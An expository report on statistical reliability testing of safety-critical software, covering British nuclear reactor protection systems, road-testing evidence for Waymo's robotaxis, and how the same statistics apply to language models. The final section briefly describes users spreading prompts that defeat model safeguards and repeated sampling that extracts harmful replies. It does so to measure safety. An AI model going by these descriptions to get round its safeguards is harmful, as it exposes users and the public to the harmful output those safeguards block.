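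An operator can also improve the calculated result by claiming a lower demand frequency, f. Suppose four minor control systems might each stop a disturbance before the protection system has to act, and the operator claims that each fails one time in ten. If their failures were independent, together they would cut the demand frequency by a factor of 10,000, though none of them would have had to meet a strict standard. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of this because it is hard to tell whether the systems share a software fault. It wants the combined probability of failure claimed for such systems to be no lower than about 10^-1. The task force likewise rules out replacing one system rated at 10^-4 with four rated at 10^-1.

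### The ceiling on the claim

ONR sorts systems into three classes by their importance to safety. Each class has a reliability figure that ONR will initially accept and a limit that the operator can reach with stronger evidence.

| Class | Initial claim | Best claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| 2 | 10^-2 | 10^-3 |
| 3 | 10^-1 | 10^-2 |

These figures apply to the whole computer-based system, including hardware. They also cover chips configured with a programming-like language, because ONR considers such chips about as complex as software. The task force says that regulators must treat any claim below 10^-4 for a single software-based system "with extreme caution". It says its positions still apply when a plant proposes newer technology, including machine learning.

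The 10^-4 limit does not come from a formula. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that Littlewood chaired for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, gives the British limit as 10^-5 in one place and 10^-4 in another. ONR describes its figure as the best that anyone can justify "with current techniques", and would consider a case for a lower one if software engineering improved.

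Littlewood and Strigini's objection to applying one limit to every system has some merit here. If each demand takes five minutes, ten sets of equipment could run 460,000 tests in a little over five months. By the formula, those tests would support a claim of 10^-5 at 99% confidence, but the operator would normally get no credit for the extra work.

There is still a good reason for a limit somewhere near 10^-4. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the simulator omits a kind of fault that makes up 1% of real demands and that the software fails on all of them. This doubt adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 10^-5, to the probability of failure on the next demand, however many simulated tests the software passes. That is small compared with a claim of 10^-4, but it equals the entire failure probability allowed by a claim of 10^-5. A fixed limit is a crude allowance for such doubts, which are hard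 to estimate and easy to leave out.

The ceiling also applies at a particular level of confidence. For the safety argument, ONR wants figures that hold with 95–99% confidence. For a plant's overall risk model, which adds up the contributions of hundreds of components, it accepts a best estimate with 50% confidence. Supporting a figure of 10^-4 then takes about 7,000 failure-free tests, instead of the 46,000 needed for 99% confidence. An operator who has run all 46,000 can put a lower figure into the risk model, about 1.5 × 10^-5 by the formula. This avoids adding up many pessimistic figures, but the same safety case may then give two different failure probabilities for the same software.

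### Two kinds of evidence

ONR expects an operator to support its claim with two "legs". The first, production excellence, is evidence that the developers specified, wrote and tested the software well, similar to the evidence that aviation regulators ask for. The second, independent confidence building, is an examination of the finished product by people who had no part in producing it.

The independent team normally has to wait until the manufacturer has finished its own checks and corrections. It should also use different methods where it reasonably can. For example, it might analyse the code with a different tool, which could find faults that the manufacturer's tool cannot detect. Kuball (2024), in slides on practice at EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, lists possible measures for this leg, including analysing the code, checking the development tools, reviewing records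 of earlier use and black-box testing.

If the independent team finds many faults, ONR requires the operator to do more than fix them. The operator has to go back through the production process to find out whether similar mistakes occurred elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. Finding many serious faults in a program that had supposedly passed every check suggests that those checks may have missed others. This is the reasoning behind Littlewood and Wright's stopping rules, in which a failure counts as evidence about the whole program.

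The legs are less independent than the name suggests, because both start from the same specification of what the system has to do. If the specification gives the wrong pressure limit, the developers may implement that limit correctly and the independent team may confirm that they did. ONR asks the independent team to examine the specification too, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

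An operator can claim 10^-4 without having run 46,000 tests. ONR "highly recommends" statistical testing but does not always require it, and wants the case for software to rest mainly on analysis and good practice. It links each class to the techniques recommended in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Littlewood and Strigini find it "astonishing" that users of that standard still do not agree on what its recommended practices imply about a system's dependability. A 10^-4 claim based on practices alone therefore has the same weakness as aviation's software levels. The ceiling makes this weakness less serious, because even an operator who is wrong about the software has had to provide any protection beyond 10^-4 by other means.

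Testers can sometimes use the same statistical tests to meet a reliability target and to exercise the code thoroughly. REF 2021, a British assessment of university research, describes work at Bristol in which May, Kuball and Hughes showed how to choose such tests. The nuclear industry paid for most of that work.

### Sizewell B

British regulators worked out much of this approach on Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk. Its safety case required the protection as a whole to fail on no more than one demand in ten million, or 10^-7. Showing this directly by testing, at 99% confidence, would take 46 million demands, or more than 400 years at five minutes each.

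According to Littlewood, the designers backed up the primary protection system, which had about 100,000 lines of code, with a much simpler hard-wired system. The primary system had four sets of equipment and shut the reactor down if two of them signalled for it. This arrangement tolerates a broken circuit board well, but not a software fault that affects all four sets.

According to an October 1991 statement in UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not consent to the software's use until Nuclear Electric, the operator, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectors wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from the prototype to the finished system.

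Part of the independent work was static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. Analysts used a tool called MALPAS to work out how each part of the code turned inputs into outputs, so they could compare the result with the specification. For example, if a procedure should shut the reactor down when pressure reaches 160 bar, but the programmer wrote "greater than 160", the analysis would show that the procedure would not shut the reactor down at exactly 160, even if nobody had tested that value.

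Littlewood describes the static analysis of the Sizewell B primary protection system as the largest exercise of its kind attempted until then, but verification was incomplete because some of the more complex code could not be analysed. One difficulty was that the analysts were working on software that already existed, as the title of Ward (1993), *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, suggests. The 1998 study group later urged designers to consider from the start how they would demonstrate safety.

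Analysing the source code also does not show that the reactor's computers run the same program. The developers wrote most of it in a language called PL/M-86, and a compiler translated it into the machine code stored in the computers' memory chips. A compiler bug could therefore introduce a fault into the machine code that nobody would find by reading the source code. In 1992, Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric presented a paper on demonstrating that the contents of the chips matched the source code. ONR now expects a similar check for every class 1 safety system. Engineers translate the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification, by hand or with software.

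Nuclear Electric also tested the running system. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme planned for the second half of that year, using a representative set of the equipment and a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The testing was intensive, but Littlewood points out that the tests were not statistically representative of real demands, so they could not directly support an estimate of the failure probability.

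The assessors had to combine the production record, the static analysis and these tests by judgement. The original requirement for the primary system was 10^-4, but Littlewood reports a consensus that the evidence justified only 10^-3. A reassessment of the rest of the plant's safety case then showed that 10^-3 was enough. ONR gives the resulting figures as typically 10^-3 for the primary system and 10^-4 for the secondary, which multiply to give the required 10^-7.

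Researchers put the software through extensive statistical testing after the plant had its licence, so the results played no part in the regulator's decision. Littlewood mentions this test directly after giving 46,000 as the number of failure-free demands needed for 10^-4, but he does not report how many demands, if any, the software failed.

The 10^-7 is much less certain than the 10^-3, because it depends on how often the two systems fail on the same demand. Suppose the secondary system failed on 1% of the demands on which the primary failed, perhaps because engineers had misjudged the same kind of accident when they designed both. The combined probability would be 10^-5, which is 100 times higher than 10^-7. ONR says the justification relied on the secondary being a simple hardware system. This makes a shared fault less likely, but nobody could confirm the 10^-7 by testing.

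Littlewood's illustration for a plant of this type is more cautious. He assumes a failure probability of 10^-4 for the software and a 1% chance that the simple system has any design fault, which gives 10^-6. To reach 10^-7 by the same reasoning with software at 10^-3, an assessor would have to be 99.99% sure that the simple system had no design faults.

### A requirement of one in a billion

The UK EPR, the next reactor proposed for Britain, needed protection with a failure probability of 10^-9 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini complained that there had been no matching progress in showing that such requirements had been met. If the software is at the 10^-4 ceiling and a simple backup is also at 10^-4, the product of their failure probabilities is 10^-8, still ten times too high. The operator therefore needs a third layer or a backup ten times less likely to fail, and each additional layer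 needs its own argument that it will not fail along with the others.

The designers had originally relied on computers for both the main protection and the backup. British inspectors objected during their review, and EDF and AREVA, the companies behind the design, agreed to add a safety system without computers. This brought the design closer to Sizewell B's. The 10^-9 figure still could not be measured, but it no longer depended on two large programs failing independently.

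The software also had to go through the two legs. EDF Energy (2012), part of the reactor's safety report, records that a section on both legs, including statistical testing, was added in 2011. The first plants of this design in Britain are at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. In 2020 the engineering firm Atkins was hired to check the protection software there before any fuel is loaded. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that Atkins would use MALPAS again and expected the work to be the largest formal proof yet completed with it.

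### Canada and the United States

The same problem arose at Darlington, in Ontario, at about the same time as at Sizewell B. Each Darlington reactor has two computer-controlled shutdown systems that work in physically different ways. One drops rods into the reactor, and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Around 1990, Canada's regulator was not satisfied that the software was safe, and it consulted David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long argued for writing requirements in precise mathematical tables.

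To see what the tables are for, suppose a system should shut the reactor down at a pressure of 160 bar and cancel the shutdown signal only when the pressure has fallen to 155 bar, so that the signal does not switch on and off repeatedly around a single value.

| Pressure | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| 160 bar or more | On |
| Between 155 and 160 bar | Same as before |
| 155 bar or less | Off |

A reader can check that every possible pressure falls in exactly one row. At Darlington, one group wrote tables like this from the requirements, another wrote tables from the code without using the requirements, and reviewers compared the two. If a programmer had wrongly put 160 bar in the middle row, the tables would differ. Unlike a test, the comparison covers every value, but it depends on people making each table correctly.

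The review of Darlington's software was slow and expensive, and it delayed the plant. The regulator eventually allowed the plant to operate but wanted the software redesigned, because the existing code would be too hard to change safely. Like a proof, the tables used in the review give some reason to believe that a program has no fault of the relevant kind, but they do not provide a failure probability.

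ONR would now accept Canada's combination of two computer-controlled systems only as a special case. It expects a simple hardware system where the plant needs a failure probability below 10^-4, because separately written programs may fail on the same demands. Two programs that each have a failure probability of 10^-3 would together reach 10^-6 if they failed independently, but the regulators' task force, which includes Canada's present regulator, accepts that the true figure could be as high as 10^-3, the same as for one program alone.

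The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has taken part in the task force's meetings since 2009. It publishes the shared positions as a technical reference but does not endorse them for its own use. The NRC usually assesses software by examining what would happen if it failed. An applicant divides the protection system into blocks, assumes that a shared fault disables every copy of the same software at the moment of an accident, and shows that something sufficiently different would still protect the plant, such as a system that measures another quantity, different equipment, or an operator with enough time to act. ONR refers its inspectors to the NRC's method for detailed guidance.

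In that analysis, the software that fails gets no credit, whereas ONR would allow a claimed failure probability as low as 10^-4. The American question is easier to answer because nobody has to estimate how often the software fails. But the analysis does not show how often the plant would have to rely on the backup. A backup that works nine times in ten might be acceptable if the software rarely fails but dangerous if it fails often.

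The NRC has therefore also sponsored research on quantifying software reliability. In one trial, researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory used a risk model to choose realistic demands for statistical tests of a control system at a test reactor in Idaho. The method is much like the British one, and it too works only if the model includes the demands that will actually occur.

### What the approach costs

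Designing a plant so that its software need not be ultra-reliable lets the operator gather real evidence for the reliability it claims. It also limits the damage if that evidence is wrong. Suppose the software fails on one demand in 100 instead of the claimed one in 10,000, and a demand comes once a year. If the software is the only protection, the operator should expect an accident about once a century. With an independent backup that fails on one demand in 1,000, the expected rate is about once in 100,000 years, which is far worse than intended but not immediately disastrous.

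The backup has drawbacks. It needs maintenance and testing, and it can shut the reactor down when nothing is wrong. ONR treats these false actions as possible starting points for accidents because they disturb the plant.

Checking software can also be expensive. The 1998 study group called recent British experience "very expensive" per safety function, given the "rather modest integrity" the regulator had accepted. A pessimistic rule may also distort a plant's risk model and lead to spending on the wrong improvements. Research published by ONR recommends more guidance on modelling digital systems in finer detail, partly to reduce conservatism.

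A plant that used no computers would give up safety benefits. The study group pointed out that computers can monitor a plant more thoroughly, test themselves for broken parts and replace hardware that would wear out. It also warned that designers tend to use software's flexibility to add unnecessary functions, which make the system harder to check. The British arrangement keeps most of the benefits in the primary system and gives the backup very little to do.

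That arrangement is becoming harder to maintain because simple hardware is disappearing from the market. The task force notes that manufacturers are replacing conventional sensors with "smart" ones that contain microprocessors and software. If the primary and backup systems used the same model of smart sensor, a single software fault could give both wrong readings, even if the backup's own logic contained no software. Engineers who want dissimilar systems now have to check for software in components that once contained none.

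The approach also depends on having a safe action to take. A reactor can usually shut down, but an airliner cannot switch off its controls in flight. Even after a reactor shuts down, its fuel continues to produce heat, so the cooling has to keep working for days or longer. The reliability of software that runs the pumps for that long has to be stated as a failure rate per hour, and ONR does not accept statistical testing for systems that operate continuously.

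## What road testing can show about self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to work continuously, like an aircraft, and some of its software is trained on examples, so reviewers cannot trace that software line by line to written requirements. But its reliability target is much lower than an aircraft's, because most people would compare it with human drivers. Human drivers crash often enough that researchers can measure their crash rate and compare it with a large fleet's.

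### The distance needed to match human drivers

By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles on public roads and had been in 11 crashes. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to show they were safe.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the failure-free formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

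Estimating the death rate takes much longer. The margin of error of an estimate based on x deaths is about 1.96/√x, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human death rate, it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to reach that number.

Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers. If H is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's, the distance needed to show that the fleet is safer, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is

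n = λ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))².

The test would need 11 billion miles. A test of 5 billion miles would miss the improvement half the time. If the cars were only 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles.

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
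| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini agreed that anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving would have to wait a long time.

### What Waymo's fleet has recorded

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes. The ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own counts.

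| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Injury crashes are common enough to conclude firmly that their rate is lower than the benchmark. Serious injuries are much rarer, but the gap between three and an expected 58 is too large to be due to chance. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, by its own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the present total. The company says it has used the same methods since.

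The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison covering about 50 million driverless miles up to December 2024. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies must send to the federal regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 driverless Waymo crashes met this standard. The resulting crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

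This is good support for Waymo's claim, although the IIHS researchers also had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

Minor crashes are the most common, but driving more miles doesn't make them easy to compare with human drivers' crashes. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Human drivers leave about 60% of crashes that only damage property unreported. This is a test oracle problem, because company and human crash reports define failure differently. Teoh and colleagues judged that people would probably or possibly have reported only 22% of 736 public-road crashes from all companies.

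### How the human benchmark works

Waymo calculates its benchmark by dividing the number of police-recorded crashes in the counties where it operates by the miles people drive there. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and then makes two adjustments that raise the benchmark.

The first adjustment allows for unreported injuries. The regulator estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the benchmark either way, but eight percentage points of the reduction depend on a national estimate that may not suit these cities.

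The other adjustment allows for where the cars drive. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with 4, the average people would have on the same mixture of streets.

Teoh and colleagues did not make this adjustment within each urban area, and their results vary more between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. If Waymo's cars spent more of their time on San Francisco's busiest streets than other drivers did, the 35% may understate their advantage.

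Crash rates also depend on whether you count crashes or the vehicles in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts vehicles in crashes for both its own fleet and human drivers. Comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with human crashes per mile would make a fleet as safe as human drivers look nearly twice as dangerous.

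### Objections to the comparison

The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics think comparing this average with new, sensor-laden vehicles mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect of adding its cars to existing traffic. That effect is useful for a city to know, but a passenger who would otherwise drive sober in a new car needs a different comparison.

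Testing against a stricter benchmark would also take longer. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover a negligible share of the miles, the death rate without them is roughly 0.64 per 100 million miles, and the required failure-free distance rises from 275 million to about 470 million miles.

Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limitations of the IIHS study. The figure for all injuries therefore probably makes the driving look somewhat safer than it is. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction, though, because an empty car is as dangerous to a pedestrian as a full one, and Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians against about 94 expected.

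Neither comparison covers freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Waymo's count also leaves out crashes that its cars may have caused without touching anything, because police records would not list a human driver's car in such a crash either. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. This is a fair reason not to treat the figures as a complete account of safety, but it does not mean the injury counts are wrong.

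### Whether the fleet is safer on deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. At most three of the crashes in this combined category could have been fatal, although some reports may still be missing. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024.

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 5% chance of having none. So even a record with no deaths would only just support the weakest of the three claims in their table. One death would raise the distance needed for that claim to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. The national rate is also a rough benchmark for city streets, because it includes freeways and rural roads.

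A fleet can now drive these distances. Infobae reports that Waymo's total is 50 million miles higher than in the company's previous report, and Quartz (2026) puts it at more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, it would have passed 275 million miles early in July 2026.

The time needed for a convincing result depends mostly on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. If they prevent 80% of deaths, about the same share as for injuries, a 578-million-mile test that allows at most two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that they are safer. At the present pace, the fleet would reach that mileage around the end of 2027. If the cars prevent only 20% of deaths, the 11 billion miles needed would take about 55 years.

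The larger reduction in serious injuries gives some support for inferring the death rate from injuries, without waiting for enough data on deaths. But fatal crashes with human drivers often involve drink or high speed, and software can fail in ways that people rarely do. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Later, a car belonging to Cruise, another robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues warn that such cases may not be representative, but each helped close a company's programme. A reduction in ordinary collisions is weak evidence of how often cases like these will happen.

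### Updates, new cities and rare faults

The 271.3 million miles were driven with many versions of the software, and the failure-free formula does not account for changes between versions. Kalra and Paddock expected that improvements made during a long test would increase the miles needed.

Waymo's fleet now drives enough miles to check the injury rate of each software version separately. At 50 million miles a quarter, it has between two and three injury crashes a week, whereas human drivers would have about 15. If an update to the whole fleet made the cars as bad as human drivers, Waymo would probably notice within a fortnight. Deaths are much rarer, with only about one every six months even at the human rate, so an update that doubled the risk of death could be replaced before anyone noticed.

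New cities change the operational profile. Waymo's cars have driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area with no serious injuries, which the company reports as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta result alone is therefore weak evidence, although the results from other cities make it more plausible that it wasn't luck. None of the cities has much snow, so the record doesn't show how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

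A small fleet is unlikely to encounter rare faults. If a particular arrangement of roadworks made the car do something dangerous once in 10 million miles, Google's 1.3 million test miles would have had a 12% chance of revealing it, while the present fleet would encounter it about five times a quarter. Every car with the same software would have the fault, unlike a bad habit that affects only one driver. A large fleet helps find such faults, but people on the road are exposed to them in the meantime.

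### What prior evidence saves

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues tried to reduce the miles of testing needed by using conservative Bayesian inference, which reasons from a worst-case prior. They found that prior knowledge could help substantially, provided the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing.

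An example shows how large the saving can be. Let b be the human death rate and ε a goal ten times lower. Before any road testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets the goal. In the worst case, the true rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above b. She can be 95% confident that the car is no worse than human drivers after

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(b − ε)

miles without a death.

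| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

An assessor who starts out 95% confident that the car meets the reliability target needs no road testing, while one who starts out 50% confident needs slightly more miles than the failure-free formula gives. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes from Zhao's method that relatively high prior confidence could make the testing feasible.

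A single death undoes most of the reduction in required miles. Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence also believes that no car could have a death rate below a hundredth of the human one. In the worst case for her, a good car has exactly that minimum rate. A death would then be very unlikely with a good car, so if one occurs, it is evidence that the car is bad. After one death, she needs about 500 million miles instead of 76 million.

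The 90% is hard to justify when the car depends on machine learning. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the earlier study, observes that most established ways of gaining assurance don't work for machine learning, so road testing matters more. The method therefore helps most when there is good evidence about the design, and learned components tend to lack that evidence.

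One possible remedy is a simple safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, suggest automatic emergency braking with a basic sensor such as radar, which engineers can check by traditional methods for a limited task. They admit that it can brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. It also covers only some hazards, so confidence in the braking system does not justify the same confidence in the whole car.

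Zhao and colleagues also examined updates. They fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver took over from a Waymo test car. Disengagements are common enough to reveal a trend, but their link to deaths is uncertain. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that each version would still need some road testing.

### Where the limit still applies

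Cars and aircraft differ in the target rate and the hours available. The table uses the failure-free formula and Kalra and Paddock's speed of 25 miles per hour.

| Limit | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Human injury crashes where Waymo drives | 9 × 10^-5 | 32,000 |
| Human-driven deaths, national rate | 3 × 10^-7 | 11 million |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 10^-9 | 3 billion |

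At that speed, Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours. That is ample for assessing injuries, borderline for deaths, and less than half a percent of what the aircraft limit would require. Kalra and Paddock were right that developers could not settle the question of deaths before release. Their calculation does not rule out settling it afterwards, and Waymo's record has largely settled the question of injuries on the streets where its cars drive.

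That evidence did not exist when Waymo began. In 2020 its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix. Even with no injury crashes, that distance would have supported an upper limit of about 40 per million miles, roughly twenty times the human rate there. Waymo says it uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether a release is ready, and uses the crash record to check those decisions after deployment. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence arrives, much like the stepwise approval that Rushby and colleagues proposed for aircraft.

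## Whether the statistics of testing carry over to language models

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT replies to each message, or prompt, that a user sends. Each prompt is a separate demand, so the natural measure of the model's safety is the probability of a harmful reply per prompt. If a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use and none of the replies is harmful, the failure-free formula gives an upper limit of about 3 harmful replies per 10,000 prompts, at 95% confidence.

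People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). At one billion queries a day, a rate at that limit would produce 300,000 harmful replies each day. The test can't rule out that many, though it doesn't show that they occur.

| Prompts tested, no harmful reply | Limit on the rate at 95% | Harmful replies a day still possible | Time users take to send that many prompts |
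|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^-4 | 300,000 | under 1 second |
| 1 million | 3 × 10^-6 | 3,000 | 86 seconds |
| 100 million | 3 × 10^-8 | 30 | 2.4 hours |
| 3 billion | 10^-9 | 1 | 3 days |

A large company could run even the last test. If its computers can answer a billion prompts a day, the test would take three days on all of them, or ten months on 1% of them. Computing is therefore a smaller obstacle here than for flight control, where the same formula requires three billion hours of testing.

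Whether the formula applies at all is more doubtful. It assumes that the test inputs match the operational profile, that the oracle judges outputs correctly, that the tests are independent and that the software does not change. For a language model, it also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

### Whose prompts to sample

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a reliability claim for a language model should name the users it covers, because different users ask for different things. In one evaluation Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get a wrong answer about 13% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the error rate would be about 41%. The shop's till likewise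 failed rarely in a corner shop and daily at a wholesaler's.

People also phrase the same request differently, and the phrasing can matter as much as what they ask. Zhao reports a study in which changing only the format of the prompts changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An operational profile for a language model therefore has to include how people phrase their requests.

A company that keeps records of past conversations can sample test cases from them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The test therefore uses real users' wording and a realistic mix of requests. They left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with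 attached files and traffic from other companies' programs, so the results describe only part of the model's use.

Even a representative sample of all users provides little evidence about a small group of them. If a group sends one prompt in 10,000, a sample of a million prompts contains about 100 of its prompts. If the model fails on none of those, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate for that group is below about 3%.

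The bigger difficulty is that some users want the model to fail. Bad weather does not adapt to an aircraft's software, but people look for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Suppose one such prompt turns up among a billion in a day, and then somebody posts it online and 1,000 people try it the next day. The failure rate rises a thousandfold, even though the model has not changed. Zhao accepts that attackers who adapt to defences need not follow any sampling model, and would handle them in a separate security argument.

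An attacker can also repeat a request. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on the first try and a harmful answer on the thousandth. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 tries per request, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

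These figures depend on an automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a set of 10,000 harmless replies to the same request would have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. The repeated tries probably exposed real failures, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change.

### Graders that miss failures

Nobody has a full specification of a good reply. Some facts can be checked, but whether an email has the right tone depends partly on who is sending it. Testers therefore rely on people or another language model to grade replies. Zhao notes that model graders tend to favour long answers and their own writing, and that in one study people missed some wrong answers, especially to difficult questions.

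An example with invented numbers shows how a grader's misses can outnumber the harmful replies it catches. The grader reads a million replies, and staff check everything it flags and confirm that 70 are harmful. To look for misses, they also read 10,000 of the replies it passed and find none harmful.

The failure-free formula gives an upper bound of 3 harmful replies per 10,000 passed, or about 300 in the million, so the true total could be between 70 and about 370. Running 100 million replies past the grader would measure the confirmed rate of 70 per million very precisely but would not narrow the uncertainty about the 300 possible misses. Staff would have to read about 430,000 passed replies to lower that bound to 7 per million, a tenth of the confirmed failures, so human review needs a very large sample just as the original testing did.

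The company could instead plant harmful replies and count how many the grader catches. That measures the grader's performance only on the kinds of harm that staff thought to plant. If the grader and the staff misjudge the same kind of harm, as two programmers may misread the same requirement, the planted replies will not reveal the error.

Checking a prediction against real use has a similar weakness if the same grader is used for both. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade the simulated replies before release and the real ones afterwards. They describe these graders as validated but possibly imperfect. If the graders cannot detect some kind of failure, it would be missing from both counts, and the counts would still agree.

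### Prompts that share a weakness

A thousand prompts may all exploit the same weakness, such as a model's willingness to write anything if the request is framed as fiction. The statistics of testing still apply when prompts are drawn at random from real use, because the chance of drawing such a prompt is the same each time, but they don't apply to many purpose-built test sets.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 prompts, made by rewording 500 requests 20 ways each. If all 20 versions of a request always succeeded or failed together, the set would contain only 500 independent tests, and a run with no failures would support an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.6% instead of 0.03%. The correct limit lies somewhere between these two figures. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so rewordings are far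 from exact copies.

Statisticians often correct for correlated tests by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 versions of each prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 prompts count as about 950 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 0.3%, about ten times the limit from the simple formula. The tester still has to estimate the correlation, which is hard when the test produced no failures.

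Messages within a conversation also depend on one another, because the model reads the earlier ones before it replies. Zhao suggests treating a whole task as one demand, such as a billing dispute from the customer's first message to its resolution.

Shared weaknesses matter more when one copy of a model checks the work of another. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which several agents running on the same model often failed together, so the group's reliability could not be calculated by multiplying the individual agents' probabilities of failure. N-version programming has the same problem, but there is even less reason to expect independent failures here, because the agents run the same model instead of separately written programs.

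### Models that change every few months

OpenAI released four models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. Pan and colleagues propose that developers document every change to a model, its instructions or its tools, and retest whatever the change affects, because earlier evidence may no longer apply.

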